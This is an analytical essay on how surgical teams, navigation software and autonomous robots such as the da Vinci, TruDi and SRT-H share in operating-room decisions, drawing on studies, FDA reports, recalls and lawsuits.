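A urologist recalled a case in which he did not know there was anything to decide. He was removing a patient's prostate and, as far as he could see, the operation was going well. He could hear that the staff were restless, but the anaesthetist, a temporary replacement who did not know the team, told him nothing. Then a senior nurse told him that the patient was unwell and that they would have to disconnect the robot. The patient's heart stopped, and he died on the table. The surgeon said that he would have seen the trouble on the monitors if he had been at the bedside.

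This account shows how completely a surgeon at the console may depend on someone else to tell him that the plan has to change. In this case, the surgeon was still in charge of the operation, but the nurse knew more about whether it should go on. The account is one man's memory of an event two or three years earlier, and it doesn't establish that a warning would have saved the patient.

Krog, Spanager and colleagues (2025), in *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*, studied six Danish teams that dealt with heavy bleeding during a simulated kidney operation and then discussed how they had worked together. The teams relied on the console surgeon to decide whether to convert to open surgery, and they valued being involved by the surgeon. They described the assistant surgeon as a go-between who could see the faces of the anaesthetic staff and pass information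 in both directions.

One surgeon asked the team whether they all agreed that they would soon have to convert, and nobody answered. An assistant nurse said afterwards that people get so absorbed in their own task that they forget to reply, and that he believed everyone knew what was coming. He may have been right, but the surgeon couldn't tell whether the team agreed, had doubts or hadn't heard the question. At an operating table, they could have answered by nodding.

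Both anaesthetists who took part were in turn reluctant to believe the surgeon's report that the bleeding had stopped, because blood can collect outside the camera's view. They wanted to know because they have to prepare before the surgeon opens the abdomen, which releases the pressure inside it and can make the patient's blood pressure fall further.

Once the surgeon decides to convert and releases the instruments, the team has to remove them and move the robot away. The surgeon must scrub before touching the patient. One console surgeon was frustrated to watch busy colleagues and be unable to help. These events took place in simulations, in a country where surgical teams have a fairly flat hierarchy. A more deferential team might give the surgeon even less information.

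### A larger part for colleagues

Several people in these studies took part in decisions, if that means proposing an option, ruling one out or picking one for the patient on the table. The nurse who saw the robot's arms approaching the patient's head ruled out the next movement. The senior nurse in the prostate operation proposed stopping in a way that left the surgeon little choice.

The da Vinci did nothing comparable. Its messages came closest, but they were about working the machine, not about what to do for the patient. The older console could show more than 300 messages and icons, and surgeons did not always understand them. One surgeon had to ask the scrub nurse what "move master grip to match the instruments" meant. Another, who had done more than 100 robotic operations, remarked that the robot had "a life of its own". When surgeons did not understand a message, they depended even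 more on their colleagues.

The surgeon depends on others mainly because of where she sits and what she can see, and she would do so even if the robot had no operational autonomy. If engineers replaced the computer with rods and cables and put her in a booth with a good pair of lenses, she would still have to ask whether the clip was ready and rely on someone to tell her that the patient was deteriorating.

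The studies therefore support the hybrid-action argument's claim that nobody can understand how a robotic team decides by looking only at the surgeon and the arms, because the machine changes what each person knows and needs to say. The studies don't support the further claim that the machine shares the decision, because it can affect what people know without taking part in their decisions.

There is good evidence that the robot changes how information travels among team members, but little evidence that it changes their decisions, because none of these studies compared what surgeons chose at the console with what they would have chosen at the table.

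### What newer models give back

Intuitive launched the da Vinci 5 in 2024, ten years after the English interviews. It shows the force at an instrument's tip on a gauge and can also pass that force on to the surgeon's hand controls. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (2025) covers 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons. The median force was 1.79 newtons with the feedback off and 1.32 newtons at its highest setting. Nobody assigned the settings at random, so gentler surgeons may have preferred more feedback.

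A pilot study in rectal surgery, *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (2026), found a much larger drop in peak force with one type of instrument, from a median of 36 newtons to 10, although it included few operations without feedback for comparison. The study compares the technology to a "safety brake", which could mislead because a brake slows a car by itself, whereas the feedback lets the surgeon feel the resistance and leaves her to ease off.

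Surgeons who already use the new model have mixed views of it. *Qualitative perspectives of early surgeon users* (Erstad, Fazal and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 23 of them in the United States. Those with more robotic experience tended to find force feedback useful for teaching but less relevant to their own operating, which fits with the English surgeons who had learned to manage without touch. One surgeon pointed out that nobody yet knows how much force is safe on a given tissue. Intuitive supplied the list of surgeons, paid for their time and had staff on the research team, so the praise deserves more caution than the complaints.

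Several of the surgeons were pleased to need less help. On earlier models, they had to ask someone to change the gas pressure in the abdomen, or walk across the room and do it themselves. Now they can change it from the console. One said this was especially useful with nurses who were less familiar with the work, because she could do things herself.

The newer robot has thus returned to the surgeon some of the knowledge and control that the older one had left with the team. Like the older robot, it makes no surgical choices. Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) warn in *The robotic PIANO* that moving a function to the console also changes what everyone else monitors and expects, though they have not yet tested their account in practice. A nurse who turns down the gas at the surgeon's request knows that the pressure has changed. If the surgeon turns it down from the console, the nurse has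 to notice the new number on a screen or hear about it from the surgeon.

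## The TruDi navigation system and decisions that rest on a machine's information

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's head, often within a few millimetres of the brain, an eye or a major artery. It is not a robot, and the surgeon holds every instrument by hand. In 2021 Acclarent, the company that sold it, added machine learning. Regulators then received many more reports of malfunctions and injuries, and two patients sued. The case has an unusually long public record, so it is useful for examining what happens when a surgeon makes decisions based on a machine's information.

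### Finding the way through the sinuses

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the bones of the face and skull. In chronic sinusitis, swelling blocks the narrow openings they drain through. If drugs don't help, a surgeon can widen the openings by removing tissue and thin bone or by inflating a small balloon. The surgeon works through the nostrils and sees with an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera. The endoscope shows the surface in front of it but not what is behind that surface. The carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, run beside the deepest of the sinuses, and disease or earlier surgery may have destroyed the landmarks the surgeon would use to avoid them.

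TruDi shows where an instrument's tip is on a CT scan taken before the operation. A pad near the patient's head gives off a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip, and a computer works out the tip's position from that current. In a step called registration, someone touches points on the patient's face with a probe so that the software can line up the head with the scan. A tracker on the forehead corrects for movement. The tip then appears on the scan as an icon that updates ten times a second, according to the documents from TruDi's 2020 clearance, which Innolitics, a consulting firm, has republished.

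The icon can be in the wrong place if the registration is poor, the tracker slips, or the software uses the wrong distance between the sensor and the tip. The scan also shows the head as it was before the operation, including any bone the surgeon has since removed.

TruDi's specification allows a root mean square error of 2 millimetres. Because this is a kind of average, one that gives extra weight to large errors, some readings can be off by more than 2 millimetres while the system still meets its specification. In simulated use, the version that the FDA cleared in July 2023 had an average error of 1.2 millimetres. The bone between the sinuses and the eye socket is thinner than 1.2 millimetres in places. The clearance documents, republished by Innolitics, show that the FDA required no clinical data for this version because bench tests were enough to establish that it was substantially equivalent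 to the previous one.

### What the machine learning does

Acclarent (2021) announced two new features. TruSeg divides the CT scan into labelled anatomical structures, so the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one, such as an eye or the brain. The surgeon chooses two points, and TruPath calculates the shortest valid path between them without crossing bone. The company's president called the software "a leap forward".

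These features do more than the icon, which only displays a measurement, like the da Vinci's force gauge. TruPath generates an option for the individual patient, so it meets the minimum standard for taking part in a decision, although the surgeon can ignore the path. TruSeg's alerts are a form of monitoring. An engineer may have set the distance that triggers an alert, but the software identifies where this patient's brain begins, and nobody made that judgement in advance.

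If the software draws the edge of the brain in the wrong place, the alert may come too late or not at all. The 2023 version let surgeons edit the labels by hand, which helps if they notice the mistake. But the published summary of that version gives error figures only for the position of the tip, not for how often the labels are right, so surgeons would have had little evidence for judging how far to trust the labels.

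### A hundred reports

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) carries the full account of an early 2026 Reuters investigation into AI in medical devices. In the roughly three years before AI was added to TruDi, the FDA received eight reports about the system, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, the fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

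Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any of the injuries.

The company is right that such reports can establish little. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using them to calculate how often a device fails or whether it fails more often than before. Hospitals under-report, the reported cause may be unverified, and the database doesn't record how often surgeons use the device. The warning applies to comparing eight reports with 100. Eight reports in three years is fewer than three a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year. If surgeons had come to use TruDi about nine times as often, reports could have risen this much with no change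 in the risk per operation. Reuters gives no figures for how often surgeons used it.

Navigation errors also predate the AI. In 2017 the FDA warned that errors in navigation systems of this general type had led to deaths and serious injuries (American Society of Anesthesiologists, *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems*, 2017). *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) collected 1,565 reports to the FDA from between 2018 and 2022 about sinus navigation systems of all makes. Imprecision accounted for 427 of the 1,834 device problems. Acclarent advertised TruDi in late 2021 as the first and only system in the field with AI, so most of those problems must have come from conventional software and hardware.

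TruDi has had such faults as well. In November 2021 Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments for incorrect calibration, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* (2021). A second recall concerned the curette, a scraping instrument, because one version of the software showed its tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a "software design change". In October 2025 Integra found that certain combinations of adapter and patient tracker might not be accurate enough, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025). None of these explanations mentions machine learning, though a "software design change" could include it.

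Most of the injury reports are about the position of the instrument. TruDi determines that position by magnetic tracking and registration, both of which it used before 2021. The machine learning labels structures and finds paths. So even if the reports are right, the older part of the system may have been at fault. The new software may also have interfered with the old, as one of the lawsuits alleges, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell. Such reports seldom help. Of the 1,401 that Reuters found about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, it identified 115 that mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

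### The two lawsuits

The two patients who had strokes underwent sinus operations in June 2022 and May 2023, and both sued in Texas. One alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology and rushed it to market despite a warning. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, partly because a court order protects much of the evidence. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence about the device than two cases with different surgeons would be.

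Both suits were still going on in February 2026. In the state case, the appeals court had sided with Acclarent on a procedural point and directed the trial court to withdraw an order it had granted to the patient (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). In the federal case, the two sides were arguing over what evidence they had to hand over, and the judge urged them to resolve the dispute themselves (Mealey's, 2026, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*).

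A patient's lawyer told the court that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true, the surgeon chose to advance the instrument without knowing the artery was close, so he did not weigh the danger to it and accept it.

### Following wrong advice

A surgeon could end up in that position by following the display even though the endoscope or her knowledge of anatomy suggests that it is wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. She could also end up there because she has no good evidence apart from the display, in which case following it is reasonable. Nobody outside the court can tell which of these, if either, happened in the Texas cases.

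Experiments can only measure the first, because participants need some way of reaching the right answer without the machine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10, which built the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

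| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, although they could see the images themselves. The gap in accuracy between cases with correct and misleading suggestions overstates the harm, because it also includes any help from the correct suggestions. An AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also be a poor product. Readers might watch for errors less if they were rarer, so it is hard to say whether the high error rate made the effect larger or smaller.

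*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a more recent radiography study, measures the effects of correct and incorrect AI feedback separately. Participants first interpreted the images on their own, then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas that led to it, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with students' accuracy falling by 9.6 points. The drop was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, plausibly because people who have already committed to an answer are harder to mislead. If so, a surgeon would benefit from deciding where she thinks the tip is before she looks at the screen.

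People may also distrust advice and follow it anyway. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes an experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, judged recommendations on short written cases. They reported trusting the incorrect recommendations less than the correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Specialists may be less likely to follow incorrect advice. The same paper contrasts its result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

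None of these people was operating inside a patient's head, so it is uncertain whether the findings apply to surgery, but there is reason to think that navigation is one of the harder cases. Users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and explanations from the AI don't reliably help. A surgeon can't look through bone to check a navigation system the way a radiologist can look at a mammogram again.

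Clinicians can also trust a machine too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance and related biases in 10 of them, but it also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and some who lost trust in the AI after seeing it make an error, even though it was performing as well as expected. A surgeon who stops using an accurate map after one bad reading may put the next patient at greater risk.

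### A veto she can use

Manufacturers and regulators often point out that the surgeon can always overrule the machine. This is true of TruDi, since it can't move anything. The surgeon has a formal veto, meaning that nothing prevents her from rejecting what the system shows. For that veto to be effective, she must also be able to tell in time when to reject it.

An invented example, not based on TruDi's real error rate, shows how errors can get through even when the surgeon can veto every reading. Suppose a system gives 1,000 readings, of which 20 are wrong by enough to matter, and the surgeon catches a quarter of the wrong ones. She rejects 5 and acts on the other 15.

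Telling her to be more suspicious may not help much. Suppose she also doubts one in twenty of the 980 correct readings. That makes 49 false alarms and only 5 justified ones, so when she distrusts the machine, it is right about ten times out of eleven. A sensible surgeon learns to discount her doubts, and may then catch even fewer of the errors. She needs a check that is more accurate than her hunches. If it exposed 18 of the 20 wrong readings and raised few false alarms, she would have good reason to act on its warnings.

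Surgeons can make such a check on the position of the tip. In 2017, the FDA advised them to place the instrument on a landmark they can identify, compare its real position with the one on the screen, and repeat this throughout the operation. If the two disagree and troubleshooting doesn't fix the problem, they should stop relying on the system. The check takes little time and doesn't require them to understand the software. But a reading that is right at one landmark can still be wrong deeper in the skull, where there may be nothing familiar to touch. The check also doesn't show whether the software has labelled the anatomy correctly, because the icon can be in the right place on a mislabelled scan.

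Some surgeons use their veto. In the study of 1,565 reports, they were more likely to abandon navigation over imprecision than over other device faults, with an odds ratio of 1.5. Leaks of brain fluid were also far more common with imprecision, with an odds ratio of 16.5, but there were only 14 leaks, and the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 74. We can't determine from these reports how often the veto fails, because nobody reports an error that goes unnoticed and harms no one. Some surgeons may also have discovered the imprecision only because of the leak.

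Colleagues are less of a safeguard here than they were with the da Vinci. A nurse who saw the robot's arms approaching a patient's head had information that the surgeon lacked. In sinus surgery, the assistant and the nurse look at the same endoscope picture and the same icon as the surgeon. If she asks whether they agree that the tip is clear of the artery and everyone says yes, their answers all rest on the same reading. A colleague who had watched the registration closely and could tell her that it went badly would help more.

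### When the colleague is wrong

Surgeons relied on information they couldn't check long before navigation systems existed. Suppose a pathologist phones the operating room during a cancer operation and wrongly reports that the edge of the sample is clear. The surgeon closes the wound, and a week later a fuller examination shows that some of the tumour remains. Most people would say that the pathologist made the mistake but that the decision to stop was still the surgeon's, even though she couldn't have checked the slide herself from the operating table.

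So relying on a premise she can't check doesn't by itself take the choice away from her, but it does limit what her choice can accomplish. Once she hears that the edge is clear, she has almost no reason to cut further, so the report largely determines what she does. Likewise, when the screen shows the instrument well away from the artery, she chooses to advance and could have stopped, but the display has largely determined where the instrument goes. Calling the choice "wholly" hers correctly identifies who had the authority, but it is misleading about why she chose as she did.

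The pathologist and the machine each have advantages. The surgeon can ask the pathologist how sure he is. The pathologist can say that the sample is too damaged to judge, or phone back ten minutes later with second thoughts, and he will have to explain himself if he was careless. An icon can look as sharp when it is 4 millimetres out as when it is in the right place. But engineers tested TruDi's positions against those of a highly accurate robot before surgeons used it, and nobody can test a pathologist that way. The same machine fault can, however, occur in many hospitals at once. The 2023 recall covered 141 units across the United States.

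Surgeons may also defer to a pathologist and to an AI system for different reasons. They trust the pathologist because of his training and because they have worked with him. Doctors may feel compelled to follow an AI system's output because it has learned from so much data, a worry that recurs in the literature surveyed in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*. The amount of data is a reason to trust the system in general, but it offers little help in judging whether the system is right about a particular patient.

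The comparison with a pathologist fits TruDi's labels better than its icon. A pathologist identifies tissue, and TruSeg does something similar when it marks part of a scan as brain. If the surgeon turns back because of its alert, the software has ruled out a step she was about to take, much as the pathologist's finding can rule out stopping. The icon is more like a ruler, because it shows where the instrument is. When the curette's tip was not where the screen showed it, surgeons were working with a bad measurement, which can injure a patient without being part of the decision.

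## The SRT-H robot, which chooses the next surgical step

A surgeon who follows TruDi's display still makes every movement herself, whereas the SRT-H robot's software makes the movements and chooses the next step without waiting for approval. Ji Woong (Brian) Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical reported in *SRT-H* (July 2025) that the robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders with no human intervention. The organs came from dead pigs. In a patient, a surgeon can cut the wrong duct at this stage.

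SRT-H stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network used in ChatGPT, and "hierarchical" refers to the robot's two layers of software. One layer puts the next step into words, and the other turns those words into movement.

### From pictures to words to movement

The hardware is a da Vinci, which a surgeon would normally operate from the console. Two programs take her place. Engineers call each of them a policy, meaning a rule (here a learned one) for what to do next given what the sensors show. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains how they work together:

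1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest images from the endoscope.
2. It produces an instruction for the next task, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also predicts whether the robot needs to correct something and, if so, produces a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right".
3. A yes-or-no signal, the correction flag, determines which of the two instructions goes to the low-level policy.
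4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

When the robot needs a new clip or a different tool, it pauses and a person supplies it, as a scrub nurse would.

Because the instructions are in words, people can understand and replace them. The robot responds to spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head", according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). In Courthouse News' *Robot at Johns Hopkins performs first autonomous surgery* (2025), Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins group, said that during training the robot would sometimes announce a cut when it should have placed a clip. The researchers would tell it to place the clip, and it learned from these corrections.

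SRT-H learned mostly by copying recorded demonstrations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 of them, recorded on 34 pig gallbladders, each showing one of 17 tasks. Two research assistants with no clinical role gave the demonstrations after training from a surgical resident, although news reports often say that the robot learned from surgeons. The assistants deliberately began some demonstrations from a bad position, such as a gripper that had missed its target, and showed how to recover.

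The robot's ability to recover from mistakes matters because the risk of failure grows with each task. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the robot couldn't repair a mistake, it would complete the whole sequence only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Eight out of eight

The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight gallbladders, none of which were in its training data. It took just over five minutes each time and corrected itself six times on average, according to press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Trained Surgical Robot Removes Pig Gallbladders Without Any Human Help*. In one case the clip applier was heading for both tubes, and the high-level policy redirected it to one. The researchers also tried different starting positions and a red dye that looked like blood, and the robot handled both.

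Eight operations is a small sample, however. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The high-level policy was also less reliable than the perfect score suggests. It predicted the next task correctly 97 per cent of the time and the need for a correction 95 per cent of the time, but it chose the right one of 18 kinds of correction only 70 per cent of the time. It issues roughly a hundred instructions in five minutes, so at these rates it would get several wrong in every operation. The robot can still succeed because each instruction lasts only three seconds and the next one can correct a mistake such as the gripper missing the gallbladder. A further instruction couldn't undo a cut through the wrong duct, and Kim and his colleagues write only of recovering from "small, non-critical mistakes".

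The researchers also compared the robot with one expert surgeon. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it was nearly 41 per cent slower. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger explained that the team ran it slowly so that people could step in. The researchers modified the instruments so that they didn't clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same organs. The comparison therefore covers only how the two moved, and can't show whose clips would have held.

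Krieger described the robot's part as the second of three stages, after dissection and before removal, though some reports said it removed whole gallbladders. The robot worked on organs on a bench, which don't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. ZME Science reports that the cameras on its instruments are still too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery.

### What people settled beforehand

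According to Hansen and colleagues' account of the training data, people did a lot of preparation before the robot's stage began. They dissected each gallbladder until they had the critical view of safety, with the duct and the artery clearly visible. They used a third robot arm to hold the organ almost upright, roughly as it would be in a human operation. They also excluded about 10 per cent of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct.

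The order of work was also fixed. The robot puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same to the right tube. The left tube is "typically" the cystic duct, but the instructions refer only to left and right, so the robot can follow them without identifying either tube. In a patient, the hardest part of this stage is confirming that the tube in view is the one to clip. Here, people had already done that by dissecting the organ and discarding the awkward cases.

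The four decision functions divide as follows.

| Function | The robot | People |
|---|---|---|
| Generating options | Generates the movements for each task or correction | Drew up the list of tasks and the kinds of correction |
| Selecting | Picks the next task or a correction every three seconds | Choose the operation, the organ and the point at which the robot's part ends |
| Executing | Grasps, clips and cuts | Load clips and change tools |
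| Monitoring | Checks the images for mistakes and corrects them | Watch, and can stop the robot or take over |

ZME Science puts the robot's autonomy at level 4. Lee and colleagues define level 4 as the robot selecting the plan for the patient. By that definition the rating is generous, because SRT-H follows the same plan for every organ. A surgeon who tells it to clip and cut has selected a task for the robot to carry out. This fits Lee and colleagues' description of level 2, although the task is much longer than usual and the robot makes many choices while performing it.

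### Did the designers decide in advance?

According to the table, the robot selects the next step, but a sceptic could say that it decides nothing. Its designers listed the tasks in order, demonstrators showed how to do each one, and the robot only works out which task it has reached. People in a laboratory decided long before the test that a second clip follows the first, and the robot is carrying out their decision.

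This describes the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an earlier robot from Krieger's group, quite well. In 2022 STAR sewed sections of bowel together in four live pigs through keyhole incisions. Its stitches were more evenly spaced and its needle placement more consistent than those of expert surgeons, according to the review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. But STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. Engineers had written out the stages of the task and the rules for moving between them, so someone could point to the rule that made STAR go on to the next stage.

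STAR also relied on people for much of its perception. When an older version sewed bowel through a large incision, the roboticist Blake Hannaford pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that humans had placed the markers it relied on. He also doubted that the task justified so much equipment, since surgeons can often join bowel in seconds with staplers.

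SRT-H's designers decided that clips come before cuts, but nobody wrote a rule for telling from a picture that the clip applier has caught both tubes. The software learned to recognise this from examples, then applied what it had learned to an organ that none of its designers had examined for it. When the robot backs away from the second tube, it rules out an option and so makes a small part of the decision.

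A surgical trainee is in a similar position. Other people taught her the steps and their order, and nobody concludes that her teachers are making the decisions when she operates. But a trainee can depart from those steps. She can say that the anatomy looks odd, ask for an X-ray or leave part of the gallbladder behind. SRT-H's 17 tasks are all grasping, clipping, cutting and moving back to a starting position. Its corrections are small movements, and it has no instruction for questioning whether a structure is the duct.

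So the sceptic is right about the decision that matters most to the patient but wrong about many smaller ones. The difference matters when a patient has unusual anatomy. Researchers can discard the one organ in ten that has it, but a hospital still has to treat the patient. If the artery crosses the duct, either a person would have to notice and take over, or the robot would have to detect it and stop. ZME Science reports that Kim's team is exploring uncertainty estimates that would flag cases the software may not handle reliably. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites STAR as an earlier example of control that shifts between surgeon and software according to the software's level of confidence.

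Even where SRT-H does select the next step, "sharing" describes the eight tests poorly, because nobody else contributed to the robot's choices once it had started. The researchers had delegated a stage of the operation, much as a senior surgeon watches while a trainee closes the wound. The robot's mistakes during training are better examples of shared decisions than these tests, which were its most impressive result. When it announced a cut and someone told it to place a clip instead, both the machine and a person had a part in selecting the next step.

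Krieger imagines a surgeon who reads or listens to what the robot is about to do and intervenes if necessary. But the robot may issue a new instruction every three seconds, and to veto one she would have to read it, look at the tissue and object before the movement is complete. She could probably do this for a cut, which she would see coming, so letting the robot go ahead could count as taking part in that decision. Her silence during the dozens of small choices between cuts would be little evidence that she agreed with them.

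### In living animals

Krieger said in 2025 that his group's next step was to test the robot in live pigs. The most informative result in living animals since then concerns the appendix and comes from a different group, in Seoul. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits. They used these to train a policy for two general-purpose robot arms, then tested it on four other rabbits.

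The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In each, it grasped and lifted the appendix, brought up the second instrument and cut with an electric current, all in 15 to 34 seconds and without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, the left arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control. A safety limit stopped the robot before it reached the tissue, and people finished the operation by hand. All four animals survived the following week of observation.

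However, the surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which phase the operation was in. Yee and colleagues had built software to identify the phase from the camera images, but with the camera they used in the live animals, its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6 per cent of control steps. Random guessing among the four phases would have done about as well.

Earlier tests had shown that choosing the wrong phase could greatly reduce the robot's success rate. In simulation, the robot reached the tissue and closed its jaws on it safely in 81 per cent of runs when it was given the correct phase, but in only 25 per cent when software trained on the demonstration videos chose the phase. On a dead rabbit, the software typically skipped to the final phase, cutting, within about ten seconds.

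This result matters for SRT-H because it separates choosing a step from performing it. The rabbit robot could perform the steps in a living animal, but its software couldn't reliably identify the next step. SRT-H's high-level policy did this much better, but the researchers tested it in the laboratory where they had trained it, on organs they had prepared in a standard way. Tests on eight such organs can't show whether it would do as well with a different camera in a different hospital. Yee and colleagues note that software for recognising surgical phases is known to have trouble when it is moved between hospitals.

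Yee and colleagues also mention an earlier system, trained in simulation, that did smaller jobs in a live animal. It held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips.

The robots in two other recent animal studies look just as new, but they were teleoperated. A person chose each step and made each movement, so on the question of shared decisions these robots belong with the da Vinci. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian worked on a live pig's gallbladder through a pair of robot arms after 18 minutes of practice in simulation. The robotic part took 32.5 minutes, including a stall of nearly four minutes that required a software restart. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes surgeons using humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from two live pigs.

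No system comparable to SRT-H has reached patients. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, cites a May 2026 review that found the more advanced demonstrations only in animals and in tissue outside the body. Autonomous tumour removal is even less developed. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) identifies only three earlier studies in which a robot autonomously removed even a tumour-like mass. The closest system in ordinary operating rooms may be a camera system that Krieger mentioned to Science Friday. The FDA had recently approved it to follow an operation by itself, but it doesn't move the surgical tools.

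### Who should choose the step?

In both SRT-H and the rabbit robot, the movement software receives its next step from outside. Other software chooses that step in SRT-H, while a surgeon chose it with a keyboard for the rabbit robot. The technical difference is small, and a hospital could have much the same robot in either form. Two papers from 2026 disagree about which form engineers should aim for.

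Wang and colleagues' proposed "copilot" for endoscopic surgery also has two layers, but the surgeon chooses the task and starts the robot with an instruction. One model uses the video to calculate where each instrument should go and in which direction it should pull. Another turns this into movement. The surgeon can override the robot at any time. Wang and colleagues say they are not trying to reach levels 4 and 5, and that such robots can't yet carry out an entire operation.

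Within a task, the proposed robot would simulate the effects of several possible movements before choosing one, and would rely more on earlier scans when smoke or blood hides the tissue. It would explain its reasoning in detail only when its confidence is low or the surgeon asks, because a full explanation every time would slow it down, and it is meant to respond in under a second.

The Seoul result supports this arrangement, at least for now, because the robot did well once a surgeon chose the phase. But choosing a task is harder to separate from choosing how to do it than the proposal implies. Even while staying within its permitted movements, a copilot that chose which way to pull the gallbladder would change the surgeon's view of the duct, and so could affect her decision to clip it.

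Wang and colleagues also want the copilot to keep learning from one operation to the next. The safety limits might stay the same, but the copilot's choices within them could change after people had approved it. A surgeon who had learned what to expect from the robot might find it pulling differently a few months later.

Navab and Jiang (2026), in *Dyadic Partnership(DP)*, want the surgeon and the robot to work as a dyad, or pair, who "discuss and agree on decisions and actions". The robot would show the surgeon alternative plans, with the likely outcome of each and how uncertain that outcome is. It would also try to infer her intentions from her speech, gaze and instrument movements. Navab and Jiang expect the robot's role to change with experience, from student to assistant and in some cases to mentor. They present this partnership as a stage on the way to full autonomy, which Wang and colleagues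 are not pursuing.

Their main argument is that future robots will have more arms and sensors than one person can follow. A surgeon can't meaningfully command a machine that combines ultrasound, X-ray and several instruments at once, so she needs one that can explain what it has found and what it suggests. This is a serious argument against the copilot, because leaving the choice of task to the surgeon is a safeguard only if she knows enough to choose well, and with such a machine she might not.

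Steil and colleagues claimed that teams and machines already share decisions, whereas Navab and Jiang treat sharing as something engineers still have to build, and acknowledge that much is missing. No standard tests exist for how well a robot understands what a surgeon intends. Models that generate convincing video of an operation still get the consequences of surgical actions wrong, so they are a poor basis for telling a partner what will happen. Their example of an early dyadic system is a virtual sonographer that discusses and agrees on an ultrasound examination with a physician, a task very different from cutting a duct. SRT-H can announce a step and accept a correction, but to discuss the step it would also have to give a reason for it, and perhaps argue for it.

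The partnership is also less equal than they make it sound. They reject the idea of master and slave and call the clinician and the robot "equitable collaborators", yet the clinician can override the robot and remains accountable for the important decisions. They concede that accountability may become ambiguous once both have agreed on a plan. But if the surgeon wants an X-ray and the robot recommends clipping, the surgeon can override the robot, so its recommendation is only advice, though it could still be very useful.

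Discussion also takes time, and Navab and Jiang accept that fast action is sometimes important. They suggest that the robot should then involve its partner as soon as possible. During a sudden bleed, the surgeon might therefore learn what the robot had decided only after it had acted.

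## Robots and software in nurses' roles

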